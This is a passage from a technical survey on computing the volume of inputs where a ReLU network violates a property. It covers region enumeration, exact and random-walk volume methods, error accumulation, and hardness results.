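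### How a list goes wrong

All three methods are exact in theory, but programs round numbers, so they need a rule for telling a very thin region from a rounding error. Hyperlyve discards a piece if the largest ball inside it has a radius below a small tolerance. This loses little volume, because a convex region in the d-dimensional unit cube has a volume of at most 2dr if the largest ball inside it has radius r.

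The loss can be much greater if the walk can reach other regions only through the thin one. Suppose two neurons on the unit square switch at x₁ = 0.5 and at x₁ = 0.5 + 10⁻¹². The strip between these lines separates the left side of the square from the right, so a walk that starts on the left and discards the strip misses half the domain. Layer-by-layer cutting is safer here because it gets the right half by cutting a larger piece, without going through the strip.

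A walk can usually reach a region from any of several neighbours, but if two neurons have the same boundary, it can miss the region from all of them. A program that tests each inequality against all the others will treat both copies as redundant, because each implies the other, and record no facet there. RPM therefore deletes duplicates before the test.

Errors also arise where more than d hyperplanes pass through one point. In the earlier example of three lines through the origin, each of the six regions has two of the lines as sides and touches the third only at the origin. In the redundancy test, the maximum for the third line equals its limit exactly, so a rounding error can make the line look like a facet. The emptiness test of Xu and colleagues accepts the false neighbour across this line even without rounding error, because the origin still satisfies all the inequalities after the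 flip. Checking that a ball fits inside the new region removes such cases. The Lyapunov networks of the previous section have such points, and Yarbrough and colleagues give this as the reason for RPM's wrong results in the table.

Integer programming has a similar problem because solvers accept a z that differs from 0 or 1 by a small tolerance. When H is large, even a tiny nonzero z allows a neuron marked inactive to have a noticeable output, so the solver may report patterns that no input produces.

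Memory also limits a walk, because it must store every pattern it has visited. For Rejoin, a pattern takes 512 bits, so 6.4 million of them fill about 400 megabytes. Keeping all 512 inequalities for every region would take about 235 gigabytes, so a program should measure each region as soon as it finds it and then keep only the pattern. Xu and colleagues also store the patterns that turned out to be empty, which avoids repeated tests but can make the list many times longer, up to all 2ᴺ patterns in the worst case. Hyperlyve needs a list only for the parent region it is working on.

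An incomplete list of regions looks just like a complete one, so the count needs a separate check. For a single layer in general position, the formula r(n, d) gives the exact number of regions over the whole space. Gaines and Bi report an average of 696.80 regions for five networks with three inputs and one layer of 16 neurons, while the formula gives 697. One of the five searches evidently missed a region, probably because of rounding.

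For deeper networks, one can check that if one region is in another's neighbour list, the second is also in the first's. One can also test random inputs. If 3,000 random points all have patterns on the list, the missing regions fill less than 0.1 percent of the domain, with 95 percent confidence. If a point's pattern is not on the list, the walk can start again from that point. The strictest check is that the volumes of the listed regions add up to the volume of the domain.

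## Measuring the violating part of each region and adding up

A complete list of regions gives each region's inequalities and the affine map fₐ(x) = Aₐx + cₐ that the network computes there. We still have to measure the volume of the violating part of each region and add up the volumes. The addition is easy, but if the network has many inputs, measuring a single region exactly can take longer than listing all the regions.

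### From output inequalities to a polytope

As the first section showed, the polytope to measure is the part of the region Rₐ where GAₐx > g − Gcₐ. In the unit-square example, the output on the right triangle is 2x₁ − 1, and the part to measure is the trapezoid where x₁ > 3/4.

Many regions do not need to be cut. With a single output inequality, two linear programs find the smallest and largest output on the region. The region contributes nothing if even the largest output is allowed, and its whole volume if even the smallest is forbidden. A program that has already computed the region's corners, as Hyperlyve does, can evaluate the output there instead of solving the linear programs, because an affine function takes its extreme values at corners. On the right triangle the output is 0 at one corner and 1 at the other two, so only part of the region violates the inequality.

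With several output inequalities, each may hold somewhere in the region while no point satisfies them all. One linear program settles this by looking for the largest ball that fits in the piece. If the inequalities are aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, it maximizes r under the conditions

aᵢ·x + ‖aᵢ‖ r ≤ bᵢ for every i.

If the maximum is zero or negative, or no x and r meet the conditions, the piece has no volume and the program discards it. Otherwise, the centre of the ball is a violating input, and the ball is a useful starting point for some of the volume methods below.

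Few of a region's inequalities define facets, so it pays to delete the redundant ones before measuring.

### Exact volumes from simplices and pyramids

A simplex is the simplest polytope of full dimension: a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space, and in d dimensions the convex hull of d + 1 corners v₀, …, v_d. Its volume is

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_d − v₀)| / d!.

To measure any other polytope, one can find its corners, cut it into simplices and add their volumes. The diagonal from (3/4, 1/4) to (1, 1) cuts the trapezoid into two triangles. The first has its third corner at (1, 0). Its edge vectors from (3/4, 1/4) are (1/4, −1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), with determinant 1/4, so its area is 1/8. The second has its third corner at (3/4, 3/4). Its edge vectors from the same point are (1/4, 3/4) and (0, 1/2), with determinant 1/8, so its area is 1/16. The total is 3/16, as in the first section.

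The number of simplices grows quickly with the dimension. The standard way of cutting up a d-dimensional cube uses d! simplices, which is 40,320 for d = 8. Other cuts use fewer (a three-dimensional cube needs only five tetrahedra, not six), but *Convergence analysis for Lasserre's measure-based hierarchy of upper bounds for polynomial optimization* (2014) notes that finding a cut with the fewest simplices is NP-hard even in three dimensions.

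Recursive methods avoid writing out all the simplices. Pick a point p in the polytope and join it to every facet F. This divides the polytope into pyramids, so

vol(P) = (1/d) · Σ_F (distance from p to F) · vol(F),

where vol(F) is the volume of the facet in d − 1 dimensions. The facet is itself a polytope, so the same formula applies to it, and so on down to edges. For the trapezoid, take p to be the corner (3/4, 1/4). The two sides through p have distance zero. The side x₁ = 1 has length 1 and distance 1/4, and the side x₁ = x₂ has length √2/4 and distance √2/4. The area is therefore (1/4 + 1/8)/2 = 3/16.

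The recursion is fast only if it stores the volume of each face it measures, since each face belongs to several larger ones. An eight-dimensional box has about 10 million paths from the box through smaller and smaller faces to a corner, but only 6,561 faces, counting the box itself.

A third family of methods adds and subtracts simplices that may stick out of the polytope. In the plane, Lawrence's algorithm works as follows. Choose a line that is not parallel to any side, here x₁ + 2x₂ = 0. Each corner of the trapezoid then has a triangle, bounded by the two sides that meet there and the chosen line. Two of these triangles get a plus sign and two a minus sign:

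48/64 + 16/64 − 25/64 − 27/64 = 12/64 = 3/16.

Bruns (2021), in *Polytope volume in Normaliz*, gives a rule of thumb for choosing among the volume methods in Normaliz, a program that computes volumes as exact fractions. Cutting into simplices suits polytopes with few corners and possibly many facets, recursion suits those with similar numbers of both, and the signed method suits those with very few facets and many corners. Activation regions in d dimensions usually have few facets (around 2d) and many corners (an eight-dimensional box has 256), so the signed method tends to suit them. For typical weights they are also simple polytopes, meaning that exactly d facets meet at each corner. According to Xin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Algebraic Volume for Polytope Arise from Ehrhart Theory*, all earlier exact methods are impractical either for simple polytopes or for simplicial ones, whose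 facets are all simplices. They propose a method meant to handle both, but for activation regions a method that handles simple polytopes is enough.

### How the cost grows

Enge (2020), in *[Re] Volume computation for polytopes*, used a laptop to rerun a twenty-year-old comparison of exact methods. The table gives some of the times in seconds. Lasserre's method is recursive and needs only the inequalities. HOT is also recursive but needs the corners too, so the time to find them is extra.

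| Polytope | Dimension | Facets | Corners | Finding the corners | HOT | Lasserre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cube | 9 | 18 | 512 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.0020 |
| cube | 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 0.023 | 0.22 | 0.0033 |
| cube | 14 | 28 | 16,384 | 0.56 | 35 | 0.093 |
| random half-spaces | 8 | 20 | 1,115 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| random half-spaces | 8 | 25 | 2,596 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| random half-spaces | 10 | 20 | 2,180 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
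| random half-spaces | 10 | 25 | 7,724 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Adding five facets makes Lasserre's method eight times slower in eight dimensions and 19 times slower in ten. The polytope's shape matters as much as its size. With 20 facets in ten dimensions, the irregular polytope takes 90 times as long as the cube, although it has only about twice as many corners. Reusing stored faces also saves a lot of time. When Enge changed one setting so that the program recognized fewer repeated faces, the last time in the table rose from about 6 seconds to about 29.

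Most of the computations ran roughly 50 to 200 times faster than they had in 1997, but this speedup allows only a few more dimensions, since HOT is 160 times slower on a 14-dimensional cube than on a ten-dimensional one. Enge concludes that exact methods still cannot go much further than they could in 1997.

This holds for general polytopes, but some special ones are much easier. Emiris and Fisikopoulos wrote that several exact packages, including Normaliz, cannot handle general polytopes above dimension 15. Bruns and Ichim (2018), in *Polytope volume by descent in the face lattice*, replied that their experience did not fully support this claim. Normaliz has since computed the volumes of 119-dimensional polytopes from voting theory, one of them in 70 seconds. But that polytope has only 124 facets, four more than a simplex of the same dimension. The 28-dimensional cube has 56 facets, 27 more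 than a simplex of its dimension, and the signed method needed an hour on 32 threads and 127 gigabytes of memory to compute its volume.

Computing a volume exactly probably takes time exponential in the dimension. *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) shows that the problem is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, which is #P-hard, whether the input is a list of facets or a list of corners. The permanent is the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus sign. If the number of network inputs, and so the dimension, is fixed, computing the exact volume takes time polynomial in the number of facets.

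The problem is already #P-hard for a cube cut by one half-space. If a₁, …, a_d and b are positive, the part of the unit cube where a·x ≤ b has volume

(1 / (d! · a₁ ⋯ a_d)) · Σᵥ (−1)^|v| · (b − a·v)ᵈ,

where v runs over the corners of the cube with a·v ≤ b, and |v| is the number of ones in v. For x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3/2 this gives (9/4 − 1/4 − 1/4)/2 = 7/8, which is correct. With 30 inputs the sum can have a billion terms. A network with no unstable neurons has a single region, and on a box its violating set can be exactly such a piece. The exact violating volume can therefore be out of reach even when M = 1.

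### Estimating a volume with a random walk

When computing the exact volume takes too long, we can estimate it by sampling. An (ε, δ)-estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true volume with probability at least 1 − δ. In high dimensions, drawing points from a surrounding box is impractical because a polytope usually fills a tiny fraction of any box around it. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan introduced a method that writes this tiny fraction as a product of moderate ones, which *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) calls multi-phase Monte Carlo.

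1. Find a ball of radius r inside the polytope P, and a larger ball of radius R with the same centre that contains P.
2. Place balls of increasing size between them, each with twice the volume of the one before. This takes about d · log₂(R/r) balls.
3. For each ball, draw random points from the part of P inside it, and count what fraction lies in the next smaller ball. Because P is convex, the true fraction is at least 1/2.
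4. Divide the known volume of the smallest ball by the product of all the fractions.

The points come from a random walk. In hit-and-run, for example, each step picks a random direction, finds the two places where the line in that direction leaves the current body, and moves to a random point between them. After enough steps, the position is almost uniformly distributed.

With eight inputs and R/r = 10, the method needs 27 balls. With N independent points per ball, the relative standard error is at most about √(27/N), so 270,000 points per ball, or 7.3 million in all, are enough for an error of 1 percent. An exact method would usually finish sooner in eight dimensions, but random walks have the advantage that their running time grows only polynomially with d. The fastest algorithm with proven guarantees takes about d³/ε² steps for well-rounded bodies, ignoring logarithmic factors. It replaces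 the balls with a series of increasingly flat Gaussian distributions.

No deterministic algorithm can match this if it can only test whether given points lie inside the body. Lovász and Simonovits (1993) cite a proof by Bárány and Füredi that such an algorithm needs exponential time even for a very rough approximation. The proof does not cover algorithms that can read the inequalities of an activation region, so a fast deterministic approximation for these regions remains conceivable.

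Programs based on random walks can handle much higher dimensions than exact programs. Cousins and Vempala (2016), in *A Practical Volume Algorithm*, published MATLAB code that stops when its estimates appear to have converged. Emiris and Fisikopoulos report accurate results in a few hundred dimensions. Volesti, a current C++ package, includes several random walks and volume algorithms. *On the volumes of the elliptope, metric polytope, and cut polytope* (2026) compared Volesti's estimates, averaged over 20 runs, with exact volumes and reported good agreement. It then used Volesti on polytopes too large for exact computation. Another package, *PolytopeWalk* (2024), exploits inequalities whose coefficients are mostly zero.

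The choice of walk makes a large difference. A Volesti tutorial from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, used four walks to draw 1,000 points each from a 100-dimensional cube, with ten steps between points. Because successive points are correlated, the best walk's sample was equivalent to about 596 independent points, and the sample from hit-and-run with random directions was equivalent to about three.

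These programs also give up the formal guarantee. Banerjee, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Volume of a Union of Convex Bodies*, point out that the proven walk lengths are far too long to use, so practical tools take a fixed, smaller number of steps. The paper lowers the proven length for hit-and-run from about d⁴(R/r)² to d³(R/r)², but that is still 51,200 steps for d = 8 and R/r = 10, before constant and logarithmic factors. Thin activation regions have a large R/r, so a program should first stretch them into a rounder shape, which multiplies the volume by a known determinant.

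### How errors add up

Suppose every measured piece has a relative error of at most e. If the true volumes are v₁, v₂, …, the total is off by at most

e·v₁ + e·v₂ + … = e · vol(V).

The relative error of the total is therefore also at most e, however many pieces there are. Rounding while adding 6.4 million non-negative numbers in double precision adds a relative error below one in a billion.

This rule fails when some terms are negative, because the error can reach e times the sum of the terms' absolute values, and the total may be much smaller than that sum. In the first section, inclusion-exclusion added three areas totalling 1/2 and subtracted overlaps totalling 3/16 to get 5/16. Errors of 1 percent in each area could produce an error of (1/2 + 3/16)/(5/16), or 2.2 percent, in the result. For ten sets that coincide almost completely, the 1,023 terms of inclusion-exclusion are all about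 as large as the union, so errors of 1 percent could add up to ten times the right answer.

Lawrence's signed method has the same weakness inside a single polytope. For the trapezoid, the four triangles have a total area almost ten times the result. The ratio can be much larger in higher dimensions, and Bruns describes sums whose terms reach 10¹⁰⁰ while the result is about 10⁻⁶. Vinci, the program behind Enge's table, uses ordinary floating-point numbers. On one polytope with a true volume of 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵, its signed method returned 9.3 × 10⁻⁸, while its recursive method returned the correct volume.

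Exact fractions avoid the problem, and they would work for a network because floating-point weights are themselves fractions. But the fractions grow long, because each entry of Aₐ in ACAS Xu comes from multiplying seven weight matrices, and the determinants multiply those entries again. Bruns reports that adding up the fractions can take 99 percent of the running time and, in extreme cases, produce numerators and denominators that fill gigabytes. Normaliz can therefore cut off each exact simplex volume after 100 decimal places. A program that sums over regions can do the same. If it rounds every piece down, the sum is a lower bound with a total error of at most M · 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

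Random-walk estimates can also fail outright. To keep the whole sum reliable, the estimate for each of the M pieces can be given a failure probability of at most δ/M. The probability that any of them fails is then at most δ, whether or not the failures are independent.

Keeping each piece's failure probability to at most δ/M is practical even for millions of pieces. Suppose one run of the estimator succeeds with probability 3/4. The median of k runs is wrong only if at least half of them fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8), so k = 8 ln(M/δ) runs are enough. With δ = 1 percent, a single piece needs 37 runs, while each of 6.37 million pieces needs 163, only 4.4 times as many. Shaw, Sarkar and Meel (2025), in *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas*, divide the failure probability in much the same way in ttc, a program that measures the solution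 sets of logical formulas with linear inequalities. It allows each of its m polytopes a failure probability of δ/(2m) and reserves the other half of δ for a later sampling step.

The errors may also partly cancel. If they are independent and average to zero, their variances add, so 10,000 equal pieces with a standard error of 10 percent each give a total with a standard error of 0.1 percent. But walks that are too short can produce errors in the same direction on every piece, and those errors don't cancel.

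The polytopes in ttc can overlap, so it needs the sampling step, and its accuracy depends on where the random points fall as well as on the volumes. Banerjee and colleagues show how large the error can get with an arrangement they call a sunflower, in which many convex bodies share a large core and each has a small petal of its own. Suppose each petal has 0.5 percent of the core's volume. A sampler that never samples the petals is almost perfect for each body alone. But 200 petals together are as large as the core, so an estimate based on these samples gives only half the volume of the union. The sum over disjoint activation regions uses only the separate volumes, so if each is off by 0.5 percent, the total is off by at most 0.5 percent.

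### Unions inside a region

Even within a single region, the violating part can consist of overlapping pieces, depending on the property. If the property is that a particular output must not be the largest, the violating part is a single polytope, cut from the region by one inequality for each of the other outputs. But if a particular output must be the largest, the property is violated wherever any other output exceeds it. In a network with k outputs, the violating part is then the region's intersection with a union of k − 1 half-spaces, which usually overlap.

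Suppose a region is the unit square, where the network's three outputs are y₁ = 3/4, y₂ = x₁ and y₃ = x₂, and y₁ is required to be the largest. The violating part consists of the strips x₁ > 3/4 and x₂ > 3/4. Each has area 1/4, and they overlap in a corner of area 1/16.

One remedy is to measure the correct part of the region, where y₁ is at least as large as every other output, and subtract its volume from the region's. The correct part is always a single polytope. Here the region has area 1 and the correct part is a square of area 9/16, so the violating part has area 1 − 9/16 = 7/16. This requires computing two volumes per region, regardless of the number of outputs.

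The other remedy is to split the violating part according to which output is largest. The part where y₂ is largest satisfies x₁ > 3/4 and x₁ ≥ x₂, and has area 7/32. The part where y₃ is largest has the same area, and the two share only a boundary. This method requires computing up to k − 1 volumes per region, though a linear program can first rule out outputs that are never largest in that region. The split also shows how much of the violating volume corresponds to each wrong answer.

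With exact volumes, both methods give the same total. With estimates, the complement method can be much less accurate because it subtracts volumes. If 0.1 percent of a region violates the property, a 1 percent error in the volume of the correct part is about ten times the volume of the violating part. Splitting only adds non-negative volumes, so if each estimate has a relative error of at most e, the total does too.

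Splitting on the largest output works because it produces at most k − 1 pieces. A property with several alternatives, each consisting of many inequalities, can require far more disjoint pieces than overlapping ones. Shaw and colleagues found a formula whose solution set was a union of 7 overlapping polytopes, which existing tools split into 20,595 disjoint ones. For such a property, estimating the union's volume directly within each region could be faster.

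### A running bound and a check on the list

The sum is useful before it is complete. Suppose that the regions measured so far contain a violating volume v and a safe volume s. Then

v ≤ vol(V) ≤ vol(D) − s,

because the rest of the domain could be entirely safe or entirely violating. The gap between the two bounds is exactly the volume not yet measured. In the example on the unit square with output h₁ + h₂, they tighten as follows.

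| Region just measured | Violating volume so far | Safe volume so far | Bounds on the violating volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| right triangle | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 to 15/16 |
| top triangle | 4/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 to 12/16 |
| left triangle | 4/16 | 8/16 | 4/16 to 8/16 |
| bottom triangle | 5/16 | 11/16 | 5/16 to 5/16 |

To check whether the violation rate is below a limit, the program only needs to run until both bounds are on the same side of that limit. With a limit of 20 percent, it can stop at the second row, where the lower bound is 4/16, or 25 percent. Measuring large regions first narrows the gap between the bounds fastest, and sampling random points is a quick way to find them.

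Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, use a one-sided version of this bound to prove that a network behaves correctly on at least a given share of its inputs. Their algorithm builds a disjoint union of polytopes on which the network is certain to be correct, and the union's volume never decreases as the algorithm refines it. Because exact volumes take a lot of computation, the algorithm first roughly estimates the volume from random points. It computes the exact volume only when the estimate reaches the required share, and only the exact volume counts as proof.

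The bounds need a small correction when the volumes are estimated. If the estimates v̂ and ŝ have a relative error of at most e, then, except with probability δ, the violating volume is at least v̂/(1 + e) and at most vol(D) − ŝ/(1 + e).

The volumes of all regions in the finished list should add up to the volume of the domain. If the sum is too small, the list has missed some regions. In the previous section, a walk that discarded a thin strip also missed everything beyond it, so the sum would be 0.5 instead of 1. If the sum is too large, the list contains some regions twice, as can happen when a pre-activation is zero throughout a region. Missing and duplicate regions could cancel out in the sum, so it is safer to delete duplicates before adding. A program that cuts or walks layer by layer can also compare the volume of each parent region with the total volume of its pieces to find where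 volume is missing.

The result is still valid if the list misses a volume u, because the violating volume must lie between v and v + u. If u is small enough, the missing regions don't matter, however many there are. Duplicate regions are a more serious problem because they can make the lower bound too high or the upper bound too low. The check is also only as accurate as the volumes. If they have errors of 1 percent, it cannot show whether the list covers the last 1 percent of the domain, and if the violation rate is 0.1 percent, all the violating inputs could be in that 1 percent.

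An algorithm that computes only the violating volume can discard each safe region after solving one linear program. The upper bound and the check both take more computation, because they require measuring the safe regions too.

### What a full sum would take

Rejoin, the flight controller from the previous sections, has eight inputs and about 6.37 million regions. If measuring a region takes 10 milliseconds, measuring them all takes about 18 hours on one core. On a 64-core processor like the one Yarbrough and colleagues used, it takes about 17 minutes, roughly as long as Hyperlyve took to list the regions.

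The 10 milliseconds are an assumption, and Enge's times show how much the total depends on it. Lasserre's method measured a nine-dimensional cube in 2 milliseconds, and at that rate the total would fall to 3.5 core-hours. But it took 140 milliseconds for an irregular polytope with 20 facets in eight dimensions, and at that rate Rejoin would take about 250 core-hours. With 25 facets per region, Rejoin would take almost 2,000 core-hours, or more than a day on 64 cores. The simplest way to narrow the estimate is to time the measurement of a few hundred regions of the actual network.

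The ACAS Xu network has only 39,835 regions and five inputs, so even at 10 milliseconds per region, measuring and adding up the violating parts would take less than seven minutes on one core. The MNIST networks of Serra and colleagues each have 22 neurons and therefore at most about four million regions. A program can list that many, but each region is a polytope in 784 dimensions. General exact methods cannot measure such polytopes, and random walks would have to work in more than the few hundred dimensions for which Emiris and Fisikopoulos report results.

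### Inputs that are not uniformly distributed

If the inputs have a probability density p(x), the probability of a violation is the sum of the integrals of p over the same disjoint pieces. The running bound and the check on the list still work, with probabilities in place of volumes and 1 in place of vol(D).

Some densities are easy to integrate. If p is constant on each cell of a grid, we can cut the pieces along the grid and multiply each volume by the value of p there. If p is linear, its integral over a simplex is the volume times the value of p at the simplex's centre of mass. For example, suppose the density on the unit square is 2x₁, which makes inputs near the right side more common. The top and bottom triangles of the violating set then contribute 3/32 each and the trapezoid 1/3, so the probability of a violation is 25/48, or 52 percent, compared with 31 percent for uniform inputs.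 Normaliz can integrate any polynomial with rational coefficients over a polytope.

For other densities, we can borrow methods from the analysis of computer programs. Each path through a program's if-statements corresponds to a set of inputs, and these sets are disjoint, like activation regions. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) describes an earlier method, qCoral, that covers each set with disjoint boxes. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, which are easy to compute. Boxes entirely inside the set need no sampling, but those that straddle its edge do. Each of these adds its sampling variance times the square of its probability to the variance of the total estimate, so boxes with low probability add very little.

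The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the product formula fails if the inputs are correlated, as a vehicle's speed and position often are. Luo and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw points from a density q that puts more probability on the violating set than p does, and correct for this by giving each violating point the weight p(x)/q(x). The average weight, counting other points as zero, estimates the probability of a violation. The best q would be p restricted to the violating set, but scaling it correctly requires the probability being estimated. Their algorithm instead starts from a rough q and adapts it as it draws more points.

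## What can and cannot be computed efficiently

The running times in the last two sections are for particular networks. Complexity theory describes how fast the running time must grow with the size of the network if an algorithm has to work for every network. This growth depends on whether we want to count the regions, determine whether any input violates the property, compute the violating volume exactly, or estimate it. These four problems can differ greatly in difficulty, even for the same network. For example, computing the exact violating volume can be infeasible when there is only one region, as the previous section showed, while a single random input may reveal a violation in a network with 10³⁰ regions.

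An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most a fixed power of the input length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist. #P-hard problems are at least as hard, because solving one efficiently would make it possible to count the satisfying assignments efficiently, and the count shows whether there are any.

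### Counting activation regions

Counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues derive this from a theorem about hyperplanes that Nathan Linial proved in 1986 using graphs. For any graph, we can build a network with one input xᵢ for each vertex i and one neuron, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ), for each edge between vertices i and j. An input whose coordinates all differ gives every edge a direction, from the vertex with the larger coordinate to the vertex with the smaller. The directed edges can't form a cycle, because the coordinate decreases along each one. Conversely, every way of directing the edges without a cycle comes from some ordering of the vertices.

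Two such inputs have the same activation pattern exactly when they direct every edge the same way. The number of full-dimensional regions is therefore the number of ways to direct the edges without creating a cycle, which is #P-hard to compute. A triangle's edges can be directed in 2³ = 8 ways, two of which create a cycle, so its network has six regions. Restricting the domain to a small box around the origin doesn't make counting easier, because all the boundaries pass through the origin and the box meets every region.

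It may still be possible to estimate the count efficiently for one hidden layer. Efficiently estimating the number of regions that hyperplanes form, even to within a polynomial factor, is a long-standing open problem.

However, a network with few activation regions is easy to recognize, whatever its depth. Cutting the domain layer by layer never produces more than M pieces, so a program checking whether M exceeds some number K can stop as soon as it has K + 1 pieces. This takes at most about NK tests for N neurons. The hard cases are those where M is very large.

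Stargalla and colleagues show that a program can count activation regions in polynomial space by going through all 2ᴺ patterns one at a time, checking the dimension of each region and adding to a counter. A similar search over all possible affine functions counts affine regions. It is not known whether convex regions or closed connected regions can be counted even in exponential time.

### Turning a formula into a network

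The other hardness results come from networks that encode logical formulas. The following simplified construction for the unit cube uses the same idea as a proof by Stargalla and colleagues, whose network is zero except in small cubes around the formula's satisfying assignments.

Take a formula that joins several clauses by AND, where each clause joins some literals by OR, and a literal is a variable or its negation. Assume that no clause uses the same variable twice. Each of the n variables gets an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The value of a literal is xᵢ for the variable itself and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. The network computes

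g(x) = 1/4 − Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) − Σ_C ReLU(3/4 − sum of the literal values in C),

where C runs over the clauses. One hidden layer is enough, because min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) equals xᵢ − 2 ReLU(xᵢ − 1/2), and ReLU leaves xᵢ unchanged on the cube. An output g(x) > 0 violates the property.

The term min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) is the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1. If g(x) is positive, these distances add up to less than 1/4, so x is close to one corner of the cube. Suppose this corner makes a clause false. Then the value of each literal in the clause is the distance of its input from the corner, and these values add up to less than 1/4. The clause's neuron therefore outputs more than 1/2, which makes g(x) negative, a contradiction. So the corner near x must satisfy the formula.

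If the coordinates' distances from a satisfying corner add up to less than 1/4, every clause has a true literal with value above 3/4. All clause neurons are then inactive, and g(x) is 1/4 minus the total distance. The violating set therefore consists of one simplex of volume (1/4)ⁿ/n! in each satisfying corner.

For the formula "X₁ or X₂", the network has two inputs, and three of the square's four corners satisfy the formula. The violating set consists of three triangles, each of area 1/32, for a total area of 3/32.

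This construction settles two of the four questions. A violating input exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-hard. The violating volume is the number of satisfying assignments times a known constant, so computing it is #P-hard. Both results hold with a single hidden layer.

### Counting linear regions

A second hidden layer with one neuron then computes ReLU(g(x)). The output is zero on most of the cube and positive in each satisfying corner. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, the network computes the zero function and has one linear region on the cube. Otherwise it has more, so deciding whether there is more than one linear region is NP-hard.

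Stargalla and colleagues prove this for the whole input space, for any fixed number of hidden layers of at least two, and for any fixed threshold K in place of one. With one hidden layer the question is easy, because each neuron bends the function along a hyperplane, and a program only has to check whether the bends of neurons that share a hyperplane cancel.

Testing whether two networks compute the same function therefore also becomes hard at two hidden layers. A single larger network can compute their difference, which is zero everywhere exactly when the two functions are equal.

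Approximate counting is also hard. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with three or more hidden layers that has one linear region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it is satisfiable. An estimate could be too low by a factor of nearly 2ⁿ and still distinguish the two cases. For two hidden layers, they add the outputs of k copies of a network, each with its own inputs. If one copy has R regions, the sum has Rᵏ, so a difference between one region and two becomes one between one and 2ᵏ.

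These results cover the four kinds of region that depend only on the function (convex, open connected, closed connected and affine), but not M. The network for an unsatisfiable formula computes the zero function but still has at least 2ⁿ activation regions, because each boundary xᵢ = 1/2 cuts the whole cube. The difficulty is in telling whether the network computes a single affine function across all these regions.

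### Counting violating inputs on a grid

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and belongs to #P, the class of counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. They build on a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, which shows that verification is NP-complete by turning formulas with three literals per clause into networks. Marzari and colleagues show that satisfying assignments and violating inputs correspond one to one in that proof. They need this step because the counting version of an NP-complete problem is not always #P-complete.

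The theorem assumes discrete inputs, with the finest step the machine can represent. Membership in #P depends on this assumption, since a volume is not a number of solutions. The hardness result holds without it. In the construction for the cube, the only violating points on a grid with step 1/4 are the satisfying corners, so their count equals the number of satisfying assignments. For "X₁ or X₂", three of the 25 grid points violate the property, or 12 percent, while the violating area is 9.4 percent of the square.

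### Relative and additive error

Estimating the volume of the violating set to within a guaranteed factor is NP-hard in the worst case, as is computing it exactly. This is true whether the estimate must be within 10 percent of the true volume or only within a factor of 1,000. In either case, the estimate must be zero if the true volume is zero and positive if the true volume is positive, so computing it would decide whether the set has positive volume, which is NP-hard. An efficient randomized algorithm that fails with small probability is also unlikely to exist, because it would give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

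The estimate says nothing about violating inputs that lie only on a flat set, which can occur when the violating inequalities are not strict.

An additive guarantee is much weaker. If the estimate of the violation rate may be off by 0.01, zero is acceptable for any rate up to 1 percent. About 26,500 random inputs give this accuracy with 99 percent probability, regardless of the network's size or input dimension. For a formula with 20 variables and one satisfying assignment, the violation rate in the construction is about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The sampling estimate will almost certainly be zero, which is well within the permitted error but doesn't show whether the formula is satisfiable. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reaching an error small enough to tell would take far too many samples.

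### A list of polytopes and a network that hides one

The violating set of a network is a union of polytopes. If someone hands us the polytopes as a list, estimating the volume of their union to within a small relative error is easy, even if they overlap. Richard Karp and Michael Luby introduced the method in the 1980s for logical formulas:

1. Choose a polytope from the list at random, with probability proportional to its volume.
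2. Choose a uniformly random point in it.
3. Count the point if no earlier polytope on the list contains it.
4. Multiply the fraction of points counted by the sum of all the volumes.

The method counts each point of the union only for the first polytope that contains it, which removes the overlap. In the first section, the areas of three overlapping parts of the unit square added up to 1/2, but their union had area 5/16. On average the method counts 5/8 of the points in this example, and 5/8 of 1/2 is 5/16. With k polytopes, the fraction is never below 1/k, so a standard error of 1 percent needs at most 10,000k points. In high dimensions both the volumes and the points come from random walks, which must be accurate enough to reach small parts of the union, as the sunflower example showed.

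Logical formulas have the same two forms. A formula in disjunctive form is an OR of terms, each of which fixes some variables. Each term directly describes the assignments that satisfy it, like a polytope on a list, so finding a satisfying assignment is trivial, and the method of Karp and Luby estimates how many there are. A formula in conjunctive form, like those in the construction above, is an AND of clauses. An assignment must satisfy every clause, and finding even one that does is NP-hard.

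Converting a formula from conjunctive to disjunctive form may make it exponentially longer. For example, a formula with 20 clauses of the form (X₁ or Y₁) and (X₂ or Y₂) and so on needs 2²⁰ terms, about a million, in disjunctive form. A network resembles the conjunctive form because its weights give conditions on the input, and enumerating its regions is like converting it to disjunctive form.

| How the violating set is given | Is it empty? | Exact volume | Estimate with small relative error |
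|---|---|---|---|
| list of disjoint polytopes | easy | a sum, as hard as measuring each polytope | easy |
| list of overlapping polytopes | easy | #P-hard, even for boxes | easy |
| ReLU network | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard |

The regions of a network are disjoint, but this only helps once we have the list.

### Few inputs and few layers

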